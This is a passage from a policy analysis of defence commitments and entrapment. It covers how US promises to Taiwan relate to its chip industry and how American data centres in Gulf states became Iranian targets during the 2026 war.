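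Priebe and colleagues report that states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to initiate conflict. This supports the case for limited triggers, although careful defenders and allies may have been more likely to sign such treaties in the first place.

### How often have allies entrapped their defenders?

Researchers have also looked for entrapment in individual wars, mostly in American history. According to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Beckley (2015) examined all 188 militarised disputes in which the United States took part between 1948 and 2010. He found evidence that an alliance had drawn the country into five conflicts, which accounted for 18 of the disputes, or just under 10%. After studying those five more closely, he judged the evidence mixed even there. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, published by War on the Rocks, he lists them as the Taiwan Strait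 crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Since the United States had more than 60 formal allies over the period, he concludes that entanglement almost never happens.

Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, which is consistent with there being no known case of an alliance entrapping the United States in a war. Priebe and colleagues add that researchers still need to establish how common and important the broader dynamics of entanglement are.

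Counting conflicts is a poor way to measure the harm, however. Vietnam is one of the five cases, but the war killed about 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* cites political scientist Daniel Drezner's remark that a finding that holds "except for Vietnam" has a pretty big exception. The same article argues that clients, as well as allies, have dragged the United States into conflicts. A search for the influence of formal alliances could easily underestimate the clients' influence. It could also miss the cases Lind described, in which leaders have come to see the alliance itself as a national interest.

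Lanoszka's 2018 study of entrapment discusses a client of this kind, Georgia, which had American support but no defence treaty when it fought Russia in 2008. The United States did not join the fighting. This can be read as reassurance that a defender can stay out, or as a warning that informal support may give a partner false hopes. Deciding between these readings requires evidence of what Georgian leaders expected.

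A short record also provides little evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of an ally entrapping the United States in a major war had been a hypothetical 1% a year, there would still have been about an even chance of seeing no such war in 65 years. The absence of cases is good evidence that entrapment is uncommon under the terms the United States has usually offered, but it is weaker evidence about a much broader promise, or about a war between great powers, which would do exceptional damage even if it happened only once.

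### Promises about chips, data centres and AI models

None of these datasets contains a promise about chips, data centres or AI models, so their lessons for AI depend on how closely a new promise resembles an old one. A pledge to defend a country that makes chips is the closest match, because it is still a pledge to defend territory. The findings about strong defenders, public terms and conditional triggers should apply to it reasonably well. However, the challenger and the defender could both lose far more from damage to a chip plant than from damage to an ordinary province, and the data do not record what the defended territory contained.

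ATOP also omits much informal support, because it covers only legally binding treaties. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* notes that the United States has continued to support Taiwan since their formal alliance ended, but a researcher using treaty data would count Taiwan today as a state without an American defence pact. The 1995–96 crisis in Beckley's list took place after the treaty had ended, which suggests that a state can risk being drawn in even without a treaty.

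Agreements to share processors or give access to models are even less like defence pacts. They more closely resemble defence cooperation agreements, which Williams describes as two-country agreements on matters such as research, arms sales and exercises, without a duty to fight. States have made more than 2,000 of these since 1980. Research by Kinne, which Williams cites, found that they predict peace between their signatories. But a chipmaking state would want to know whether they deter a third country from attacking it, and this finding offers little evidence on that.

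A separate problem is that the data count only militarised disputes. A naval blockade of a chipmaker would count, but a ban on chip exports would not, and in most cases neither would the theft of an AI model or the covert sabotage of a data centre. If a defence pact persuaded a challenger to give up an invasion and sabotage the ally's plants instead, the data would show successful deterrence. This matters more for AI than for most territorial disputes, because a challenger can seriously damage computing infrastructure without sending an army.

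The existing studies also cannot test the warning that too little aid can be worse than none, because they mostly record whether a promise existed and what activated it, not how much help the ally expected. The finding that stronger allies deter better is compatible with the crisis game, but it does not show at what level partial aid becomes dangerous.

Choi (2024), in *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, discusses Chen's theory that a challenger's trade with its target's defence partners does more to keep the peace than its trade with the target. If Chen is right, a challenger that buys processors from the defender risks losing that supply by attacking the defender's ally, and export controls that end those sales would remove a reason not to attack. Choi objects that Chen's evidence does not establish his claim about war, so the theory is better treated as a hypothesis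 than as a finding.

Most of this research is about whether a weak ally can drag a strong defender into a conflict. Peh and colleagues point out that studies of alliance management have concentrated on stronger states, although weaker ones also face entrapment. An ally that joins its protector's chip export controls, or hosts its protector's military computing, could become a target in a conflict it did not help start. A count of American wars would not include such cases.

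## Taiwan's chips and the promise to defend the island

Much of the argument over Taiwan is about what the island makes, although researchers who compare alliances usually treat one defended territory much like another. The "silicon shield" is the claim that Taiwan's role in chipmaking protects it from attack. It could do so in two ways, and either could work without the other. China might hold back because a war would cut off chips its economy uses, and the United States might intervene because its AI industry needs Taiwan's chips.

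### What the United States has promised

The 1954 defence treaty lapsed at the start of 1980, after the United States had moved its recognition from Taipei to Beijing. Congress replaced it with the *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979), which is wide on one dimension of scope and very loose on another:

| Dimension | Terms of the Act |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, is of "grave concern" |
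| Help owed | Defensive arms in the quantity Taiwan needs to defend itself |
| Coverage | Taiwan and the Pescadores, but not the small islands close to the mainland |
| Certainty | The President and Congress decide how to respond once a danger arises |

Congress also made it American policy to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against Taiwan, but did not require anyone to use it. If China embargoed the island's ports, the President would have to inform Congress promptly. The President and Congress could then choose any response from a protest to a naval escort.

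The Act sets no condition on Taiwan's behaviour, but American diplomacy does. The United States has long declined to support any unilateral change to the status quo, whether a declaration of independence by Taipei or an invasion by Beijing. It deliberately leaves unclear whether its forces would fight. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China as a "near-peer"* quotes Trump's answer to reporters in 2025: "I never comment on that".

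Arms sales are the most concrete part of the commitment, and in 2026 they became less certain. According to AP's *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties* (2026), the administration authorised a record $11 billion package in December 2025 but had not moved it forward by May. Trump had also not yet sent a further $14 billion sale to Congress. After hearing Xi Jinping's objections in Beijing, he said he was undecided and that the last thing the United States needed was a war 9,500 miles away. Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026) reports that he later called the $14 billion package a "very good negotiating chip".

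Analysts told AP that discussing the arms sales with Xi may have violated the Six Assurances, a set of nonbinding principles from 1982. Trading the weapons for Chinese concessions would also be hard to reconcile with the Taiwan Relations Act, which requires the President and Congress to decide the quantity based solely on their judgment of Taiwan's needs.

### How official texts connect the island to its chips

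The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* attributes the attention to Taiwan "partly" to the island's dominance of chip production but "mostly" to its geography, because Taiwan gives access to the Second Island Chain (a line of Pacific islands further east) and separates Northeast from Southeast Asia. The strategy makes deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority, keeps the existing declaratory policy, and calls on allies to spend and do much more. If American leaders do value Taiwan mainly for its geography, their interest in the island would outlast its lead in chips.

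The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June on AI in national security, sets the goal of a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict" but does not name Taiwan. The government could pursue that goal by protecting the island's factories or by ending US reliance on them, and these approaches have opposite implications for Taiwan's security. Most of the memorandum concerns buying and testing AI systems, so readers in Taipei or Beijing should probably not infer much from one phrase about supply.

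### What the two presidents said in 2026

At their May summit in Beijing, Xi warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". AP's *China's Xi warns Trump that differences over Taiwan could lead to conflict* (2026) also reports Secretary of State Marco Rubio's response that American policy was unchanged and that taking Taiwan by force would be "a terrible mistake".

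The two presidents met again at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese account, Xi urged Washington to maintain the "correct position" of opposing Taiwan independence and to handle the issue "with prudence" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Xi urges Trump to oppose Taiwan independence, cooperate on AI at summit*). The American fact sheet did not mention Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that they "didn't talk about it too much" and that Xi "understands very much how I feel". Chew considers this vagueness consistent with existing American policy (*Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*, 2026).

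Other officials were more definite. The American ambassador in Beijing said that U.S. policy on Taiwan had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Taiwan's deputy foreign minister agreed that it had not changed, despite Beijing's efforts to get Washington to explicitly oppose independence (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026).

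American officials have traditionally said that they do not *support* Taiwan's independence. Saying that they *oppose* it would tighten the condition on Taipei and make it easier for Beijing to argue that a Taiwanese step, such as a constitutional change, had forfeited American help. So far Beijing has not obtained this change in wording. But Trump's remarks could leave Beijing and Taipei with different expectations of what he would do, and in the crisis game this mismatch could be more dangerous than shared doubt.

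### How much AI depends on the island

The 2021 estimate that Taiwan made 92% of the most advanced chips is dated, but Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, still describes the island as making nearly all of them. Taiwanese officials commonly say their companies make around 90% of the world's AI servers, though those companies assemble many of the servers abroad, for example in Mexico. The American share of all wafer fabrication, including ordinary chips, fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024, according to a US Commerce Department fact sheet.

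This dependence extends beyond fabrication. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao reports in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan. AMD's rival system uses Taiwanese companies for packaging and assembly, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to manufacture its first in-house AI chip. A cut-off would also affect the economy well beyond AI. Jacobs cites a 2022 industry report that forecast an 11% fall in American output if Taiwanese chips stopped arriving.

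### The January 2026 trade deal

In January 2026 the United States agreed to lower tariffs on Taiwanese goods in return for investment. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* lists the terms. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment by its firms. The United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%. Focus Taiwan, quoting Taiwan's chief negotiator, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, reported that the agreement had no timeline for the $250 billion.

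A Taiwanese company building a chip plant in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity in chips without paying the special duties on semiconductors. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company that used all of this second allowance would make 40% of its American supply in the United States.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has used the same figure to describe the deal's purpose, but he has given it more than one meaning. *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that he aims to bring 40% of Taiwan's semiconductor supply chain to the United States. In February he described his goal as a 40% American share of leading-edge chipmaking.

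The difference matters a great deal to Taiwan. If Taiwan makes 90 of every 100 leading-edge chips and the United States makes none, Taiwan would lose 36 of its 90 by moving 40% of its production. The United States could instead reach a 40% share by adding plants that make 67 chips, with Taiwan still making all 90. In an interview covered by Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026), Cheng called moving 40% of the island's capacity "impossible" and said that capacity would keep growing while Taiwanese firms expanded abroad. In September Lutnick nevertheless said Taiwan had agreed to move 40% of its chip production, according to Chen and Chi in *Lutnick: Taiwan To Bring 40% of Semiconductor Production to US*. The Commerce Department's fact sheet does not include that figure.

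It also contains no promise of defence. When Lutnick first proposed a "50-50" split of production in September 2025, he suggested that Washington would offer Taiwan "some kind of security guarantee" in return, according to *Taiwan pressured to move 50% of chip production*. The published terms gave Taiwan lower tariffs instead.

TSMC's plans have grown quickly, and the company has committed $265 billion to 12 American facilities. At a groundbreaking in Arizona on 4 December 2026, Trump put the total at $365 billion, but TSMC corrected him, saying the $265 billion already included the latest $100 billion (Stein 2026, *Trump Breaks Ground On Largest Foreign Investment In US History*).

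Taiwan's government also limits the technology its chipmakers can use abroad through its "N-2" rule, which requires their overseas plants to stay at least two process generations behind the newest one at home. Each generation is a new manufacturing method that typically fits more circuitry into the same area. The rule delays the transfer of each method but doesn't forbid it. For example, TSMC plans to make chips in Arizona with its coming A14 process, but if the rule stays in force, it must wait until its Taiwanese plants are two generations beyond A14.

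The rule only partly protects Taiwan's position in AI, because the best AI processors do not always use the newest manufacturing process. TSMC's Arizona plant produced wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025. Taiwan's advantage in AI may therefore depend at least as much on its total capacity, packaging and network of suppliers as on the newest process. Taiwan's economy minister said in July that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's production capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

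### Does dependence make American intervention believable?

Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance to Washington more than to Beijing. China wanted the island long before the race began, and Xi has tied his legacy to bringing it under Communist Party rule. Hsiao's argument is close to the first version of Feng's model, in which a more valuable industry gives the defender more reason to fight. She recommends that Washington use its dependence on Taiwan to make a business case, both at home and to Beijing, for stability in the Taiwan Strait.

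A country that needs Taiwan's chips has a reason to want peace, but not necessarily a reason to go to war once peace has failed. Intervention protects the chip supply only if the factories, their power and their shipping routes survive the fighting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* argues that American reliance creates a major stake in peace but does not make a war between China and Taiwan less likely.

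As a hypothetical example, suppose the United States would lose 60 units of value by intervening. It would gain the chip supply it could expect to save, plus any other interests it protected, such as access to the Pacific and Japan's confidence.

| Situation | Loss if the chips stop | Chance that fighting saves the supply | Other interests protected | Expected gain from intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
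| Full dependence | 100 | 50% | 20 | 70, so it fights |
| Full dependence, but war would probably ruin the plants | 100 | 20% | 20 | 40, so it stays out |
| Two-fifths of the dependence removed | 60 | 50% | 20 | 50, so it stays out |
| The same, with larger other interests | 60 | 50% | 50 | 80, so it fights |

The second row describes the main weakness of the silicon shield as a reason to expect American help. China's leaders might conclude that the United States would not fight a war likely to destroy the chip plants, however badly it needed the chips. The fourth row is closer to the National Security Strategy, which treats geography as more important than semiconductors. On that view, moving chip production elsewhere would not decide whether the United States defends Taiwan.

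Some critics think the United States should stay out of a conflict over Taiwan, however valuable its chips are. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) argues that neither a blockade nor a long invasion would justify an explicit commitment or the risk of a great-power war. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* adds that a bigger American military budget might only prompt China to match it and start an arms race.

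In the November opinion piece *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Lyle Goldstein (2026) welcomes the Arizona factories but fears that they will give the United States a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan. He thinks the investment "may come to seem like a large bribe" to secure American military protection, and that guarding TSMC's plants in Taiwan cannot justify going to war. Goldstein is arguing about what Washington should do, but his forecast of what it would do partly matches that of the people he criticises, since the shield could hardly become a trap unless dependence made intervention more likely.

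### Beijing's option of a blockade

American dependence on Taiwan's chips also gives China a way to put pressure on the United States without invading the island. According to Jacobs, national security officials have told executives at Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that even a blockade could stop Taiwan's chip exports. Every week without deliveries would harm American firms, which could lobby for intervention or for a quick settlement on Beijing's terms. Dependence makes the American promise to defend Taiwan more believable, but it could also lead Washington to press Taipei for concessions.

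The Baker Institute's 2023 scenario *Silicon Hegemon* describes how China might use this leverage. Chinese action around the island cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Beijing then privately offers to buy 51% of the company with a state line of credit. If TSMC and Taipei accept, China will protect all sea and air traffic to the island. If they refuse, its "exercises" may continue for weeks or months. The scenario stresses that the United States would have to fire first, which would be much harder to justify than resisting an invasion, especially while Beijing was offering to keep the factories running.

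The Taiwan Relations Act already treats an embargo as a matter of grave concern, so the US commitment covers a blockade. But the United States has no agreed response to one, and China would know this when deciding how far to go. A stockpile of processors would help by giving Washington time to respond without attacking Chinese ships or pressing Taipei to give in.

Some analysts have proposed making the factories worthless to an invader. A 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal recommended that the United States and Taiwan plan to destroy them in a war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* rejects the idea. The threat seems unnecessary because, as Defense Priorities argues, captured plants would be a "hollow prize" without foreign supplies. It also wouldn't deter a blockade intended to reopen the ports under Chinese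 control. And Taiwan's public would learn that their protector was prepared to wreck the island's main industry.

### Would moving production weaken the promise?

Many people in Taiwan fear that the United States will lose interest in the island once it can make its own chips. Lutnick's "50-50" proposal added to this fear, as Chung reports in *Has Lutnick signalled the end of Taiwan's 'silicon shield' against Beijing?* Lutnick answered that the United States would still be "fundamentally reliant" on Taiwan for the other half of its chips. Contrary to this fear, Goldstein expects American factories to bind Washington more closely to the island.

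Both could be right at different times, because an American plant that still needs Taiwan increases the damage from a cut-off, while one that can work alone reduces it. In June 2026, David Feith, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a forum in Taipei that the first description fitted better because wafers made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging and other steps. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that Feith dismissed rumours that the United States would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months, and expected it to rely heavily on the island for many years. At the same forum, the historian Chris Miller called talk of "hollowing out" a flawed political weapon, because Taiwan's chip industry was doing better than ever.

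TSMC also plans advanced packaging in Arizona, which would begin to make its plants there more independent. Forecasts differ on how quickly American chip production will grow. Trump expects half of chip manufacturing to be in the United States by the end of his term in 2029. Jacobs's figures suggest that projects under way would raise American capacity by about half by 2030, but that the country would still make only around 10% of world output. The two forecasts are not strictly comparable, since world output includes many simple chips, but they show that political targets may far exceed what is being built. Hsiao doubts that the American plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage.

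The years of transition could be the most dangerous, though it is hard to predict whether Beijing would wait or act early. It has a reason to wait if it thinks Washington will care less about Taiwan once the American factories are complete, but a reason to act before then if it mainly values the ability to hurt the United States with a blockade, because that leverage will shrink. Relocation also clearly benefits the United States, which could respond to a blockade without immediately running out of processors. The strongest argument for relocation may therefore be that it gives Washington time in a crisis, as long as other interests in Taiwan are strong enough to keep the promise to defend it believable.

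### Do export controls remove a reason for China to hold back?

The silicon shield also depends on how much China would lose by attacking Taiwan. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), a study of trade and military conflict, concludes that the volume of trade matters less than whether a country depends on goods it cannot replace. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption. Imperial Japan could seize Indonesian oil fields and use the oil, but China could not capture TSMC's plants and use them the same way. The paper therefore attributes the deterrent to the whole production network rather than to Taiwan's factories alone.

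Like Chen's theory about a challenger's trade with its target's defence partners, this implies that export controls can weaken deterrence. American controls already keep many of the best AI processors out of China. Pham and Scholten themselves cite Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only when leaders expect it to continue. A Chinese leader who expects the restrictions to tighten whatever he does would not see them as a further loss from attacking Taiwan.

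Beijing may also be reducing its own dependence on Taiwan's chips. Hsiao reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. She takes this as evidence that China does not want Taiwan mainly for its factories. But the ban would also reduce China's losses if a war destroyed the factories. In the crisis game, even a small reduction in the challenger's losses from war could make a previously sufficient promise fail.

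Export controls may still be worthwhile even though they weaken deterrence in this way. They may slow the Chinese military's progress in AI, which would make an attack harder to win, and China would still lose other imports, export markets and foreign equipment in a war. The harm to deterrence would be smaller if Washington told Beijing which restrictions it would lift, or at least not extend, as long as the Strait stayed peaceful.

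### Does the promise make Taipei less careful?

Relying on American rescue could lead Taiwan to spend too little on its own defence, a form of moral hazard. Feith argued that Taiwan's investment in defence, including drones and other cheap weapons for resisting a larger force, did not yet match its wealth or the threat it faced. He called this a genuine concern in Washington. Moral hazard would produce such a shortfall, but the shortfall does not prove that the American promise caused it.

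Domestic politics could also explain the low spending. In November 2025 President Lai Ching-te proposed about $40 billion in extra defence spending over eight years, but the opposition parties, which together held a majority in the legislature, at first blocked it. If Taiwan spent little mainly because it expected American help, spending should rise as that help becomes less certain. Lai's proposal is consistent with this, as it came during a period of doubt about Trump's intentions, but American officials were also pressing Taiwan to spend more, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

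The evidence of political recklessness is weaker still. Taiwan has not declared formal independence even as AI has made its chips more valuable. Its officials responded to the September summit by stressing that American policy was unchanged, and their sharpest protests concerned Beijing's claim to the Republic of China's role in the Second World War. An ally that expected unconditional rescue could have taken much greater political risks. But fear of China is probably enough to explain this caution, so Taiwan's behaviour does not show that strategic ambiguity produced it.

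Asia Times reports that Taiwan's two main parties both oppose moving half of the island's chip production to the United States but disagree on how to keep the island secure. The opposition Kuomintang hopes for peace through partial integration with China, while the governing Democratic Progressive Party wants closer links with friendly countries. Members of the Kuomintang have called for TSMC to suspend its American investments. If Washington takes too much of the chip industry in return for too vague a promise to defend Taiwan, it could strengthen the side that prefers an accommodation with Beijing. The United States would then have to worry that Taiwan might move closer to China, as well as that it might start a war.

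Taipei has an incentive to exaggerate its importance, as the ally does in the second version of Feng's model. Goldstein complains that Taiwanese officials are lobbying American foreign policy elites with the message that "Taiwan is indispensable". The defender in that model cannot check what the ally knows, but Nvidia, Apple and TSMC's other American customers know a good deal about what they buy from the island, which limits how far Taipei can mislead Washington.

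### Japan clarifies its position

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan involving warships could amount to a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Under laws passed in 2015, such a situation allows Japan to use force in response to an attack on a country with which it has close ties, even if nobody has attacked Japan itself. Previous prime ministers had avoided applying the phrase to Taiwan so directly. Takaichi did not promise that Japan would fight, and Japanese forces would most likely join a war by supporting American ones, so Japan's help would depend heavily on whether the United States decided to fight.

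China demanded a retraction. It advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped importing Japanese seafood. The Japanese government said that in December Chinese fighter aircraft aimed their radar at Japanese ones near Okinawa. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they were for the Japanese military or would strengthen it. Takaichi said she would avoid discussing specific scenarios in future but did not withdraw the remark. In February her party won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house.

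The election suggests that Chinese pressure did not turn voters against her, though they were also judging her on other issues. Her win helps make her position credible, because retreating from it afterward would be embarrassing. It is unknown whether the remark made an attack on Taiwan less likely. China's leaders may already have assumed that Japan would help American forces operating from bases in Japan, in which case she told them little new.

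The episode does show that a challenger can punish a third party, long before any war, for clarifying its position. Japan was punished alone, while any gain in deterrence would also benefit Taiwan and the United States. This gives other governments in the region another reason to wait for someone else to clarify its position first.

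## Data centres on partners' soil: the Gulf in 2026

Several Gulf governments hoped that hosting American data centres would protect them much as chip factories are supposed to protect Taiwan. Shortly before the war with Iran, Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* described this hope as untested and quoted Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies". But a data centre can endanger its host by giving the protector's enemies a valuable American target at short range.

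### What Iran hit

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran's armed forces and senior leaders. Iran responded with missiles and drones against American bases and civilian sites across the region. By 1 March the UAE had counted 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and 541 drones aimed at its territory, according to Good Morning America.

Before sunrise that day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A third, in Bahrain, also suffered damage. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes this to debris from a nearby strike, while Amazon said that a drone had landed close by (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part it played in enemy military operations (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind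 of war*). Banks, payment systems and delivery apps lost service.

RUSI's analysts think Iran very probably meant to hit the sites in the UAE, since its drones can easily strike buildings that large. An Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets". According to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, the list consisted of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel. In late March Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies it might attack, including the Emirati AI company G42.

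Accounts of the April attacks are less consistent. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that Iranian action had started a fire at a company's facility but did not name the company, and that Amazon declined to comment. Iran also claimed to have struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and the UAE denied it, according to reports collected in Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai*. Atalan's account in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* could explain the disagreement. It attributes limited damage at an Oracle building to shrapnel from an interception.

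Fighting resumed after a fragile ceasefire. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guard said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. BTW Media noted that neither Amazon nor the two governments had confirmed this, and that Amazon's Bahrain service was already offline. European satellite images later showed damage at two sites, in Zallaq and Askar. According to ICT Business, the conflict monitor ACLED dated the Askar strikes to 18 and 21 July and the Zallaq strike to 24 July. *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that Iran called the sites the "digital eye" of the American military command. The satellite images support Iran's claim that it hit the sites, but not its claim about their military role.

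It remains unclear whether the sites Iran hit did any military work. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, and Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with three other companies. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made the Gulf sites targets by giving them a military use as well as a civilian one. Farsakh goes further in the CSIS analysis, stating that the Amazon infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing American targeting data. But Just Security found no public information on whether any military used the sites, and RUSI doubts that Iran knew either way. Iran may have cared more about punishing American companies and their hosts than about disabling a particular military system.

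### What Washington had promised

None of the main Gulf hosts had a treaty that obliged the United States to fight for it. Bahrain signed the *Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) with the United States in 2023, and Britain joined in 2025. If a party faces external aggression, or even the threat of it, the parties must meet immediately "at the most senior levels" and carry out whatever responses they agree on, which need not be military. They also commit to cooperating on secure networks, but the agreement does not mention data centres. The research institute AGSI says the agreement stops just short of a NATO-style guarantee.

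Qatar received a stronger promise in an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2025, three weeks after an Israeli air strike on Hamas officials in Doha. *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025), which any president can revoke, requires the United States to regard an armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security, and to respond with all lawful and appropriate measures, including military ones if necessary. The order does not define critical infrastructure, but a large data centre would probably qualify, since RUSI notes that American, British and EU rules already treat data centres as critical or essential. A missile strike on a data centre in Doha would be an attack on Qatari territory anyway, so the reference to critical infrastructure matters more for assets such as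 undersea cables.

The UAE is one of two countries that Washington has designated a "Major Defense Partner", but it had no US guarantee of its defence. In May 2025 the two governments signed a letter of intent to plan closer military cooperation (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Department of War's *U.S. and UAE Conduct 9th Joint Military Dialogue*, from that September, covers air defence, arms sales and joint development, but contains no promise to defend the country.

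Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement and a separate AI memorandum with the United States in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the defence agreement strengthens deterrence and makes it easier for American defence companies to operate in the kingdom, while the memorandum gives the kingdom access to American AI systems. The fact sheet mentions no duty to defend Saudi Arabia. Trump also made the kingdom a major non-NATO ally, but this status carries no security commitment, according to Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington*.

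| Host | Help owed after an attack | What the promise covers | Strikes on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | All "lawful and appropriate" measures, military if necessary | Territory, sovereignty and critical infrastructure | No known strike |
| Bahrain | Immediate consultation, then whatever the parties decide | Sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity | Amazon sites in March, April and July |
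| UAE | None stated | None stated | Two Amazon sites in March, and disputed damage to an Oracle building in April |
| Saudi Arabia | None stated in the White House summary | None stated | No known strike |

### Did the wording make a difference?

Qatar, which had the strongest promise, escaped strikes on its data centres, but so did Saudi Arabia, which had no clear promise. Qatar's guarantee also failed to protect other infrastructure. Iranian strikes halted liquefied natural gas production at the Ras Laffan complex, which is among Qatar's most critical infrastructure.

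Other differences between the hosts explain the pattern at least as well. Amazon already ran large cloud operations in Bahrain and the UAE, while its AI hub in Riyadh was still only planned. Farsakh instead argues that Iran hit the UAE harder because it had signed the Abraham Accords with Israel and worked closely with Israeli intelligence, whereas Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait had kept more distance. Bahrain had also signed the accords. With only four hosts, nobody can separate the effect of a promise from the effects of geography, Israeli ties and the location of Amazon's buildings.

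Washington's response is just as hard to trace to the texts. On 5 March, four days after the first strikes, senior American and British commanders consulted Bahrain's national security adviser, as the agreement with Bahrain required. The Kingdom of Bahrain (2026) announced afterwards that all three countries would keep working together against aggression, but it listed no new measures. American forces were already fighting Iran, so they would probably have done much the same without the agreement.

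The UAE had one of the vaguest security promises but received the most conspicuous help with AI. On 10 July the United States loosened its controls on chip exports to the country. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals* says that Washington removed all restrictions on advanced chips for the Emirati government and G42. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) describes a more limited change. It says that G42 and its affiliate Core42 can buy the chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply for one unless they have become American companies, a term the rule does not define. More chips may reassure a partner, but they also give an enemy more to destroy.

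### A war that began with the defender

The Gulf strikes provide little evidence about whether a promise can prevent a war, because the war had already started when Iran launched its drones. Extended deterrence depends on how much more a challenger would suffer by attacking than by holding back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a challenger would suffer losses of 60 in a war with the United States. In peacetime, bombing a partner's data centre could raise the challenger's losses from 0 to 60. Once the United States is already bombing the challenger, the same strike might raise them only from 60 to 65, so even a fully believable promise would add very little deterrence.

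A defender can still deter some attacks during a war if it has held back some of its own. It could, for example, spare the challenger's power stations for as long as the challenger spares the data centres of the defender's partners. Baum and colleagues' proposal for protecting AI infrastructure relies on this sort of exchange. Iran had comparatively little AI infrastructure to lose, and RUSI notes that American and Israeli forces had already attacked its digital systems. The United States and China both have large data centres at home, so each would have more that the other could threaten.

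The Gulf case also reverses the usual direction of entrapment. The protector began the war and its partners suffered for it, with no real say beforehand, according to Farsakh. Ars Technica's *Iran struck Amazon data centers again amid widening war, satellites show* (2026) reported that by late July several Gulf states were exchanging strikes with Iran. Peh and colleagues' observation that weaker states can also be entrapped fits these events much better than the fear of an emboldened ally does.

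Iran is not a great power, which further limits the comparison. Washington could bomb Iran without risking nuclear retaliation against American cities. It would have to be far more careful with China, which might make its promises to a host country harder to believe. But China would also have more to lose than Iran from starting a war with the United States, so it would have more reason not to attack an American data centre in peacetime.

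### New commitments or a sound investment?

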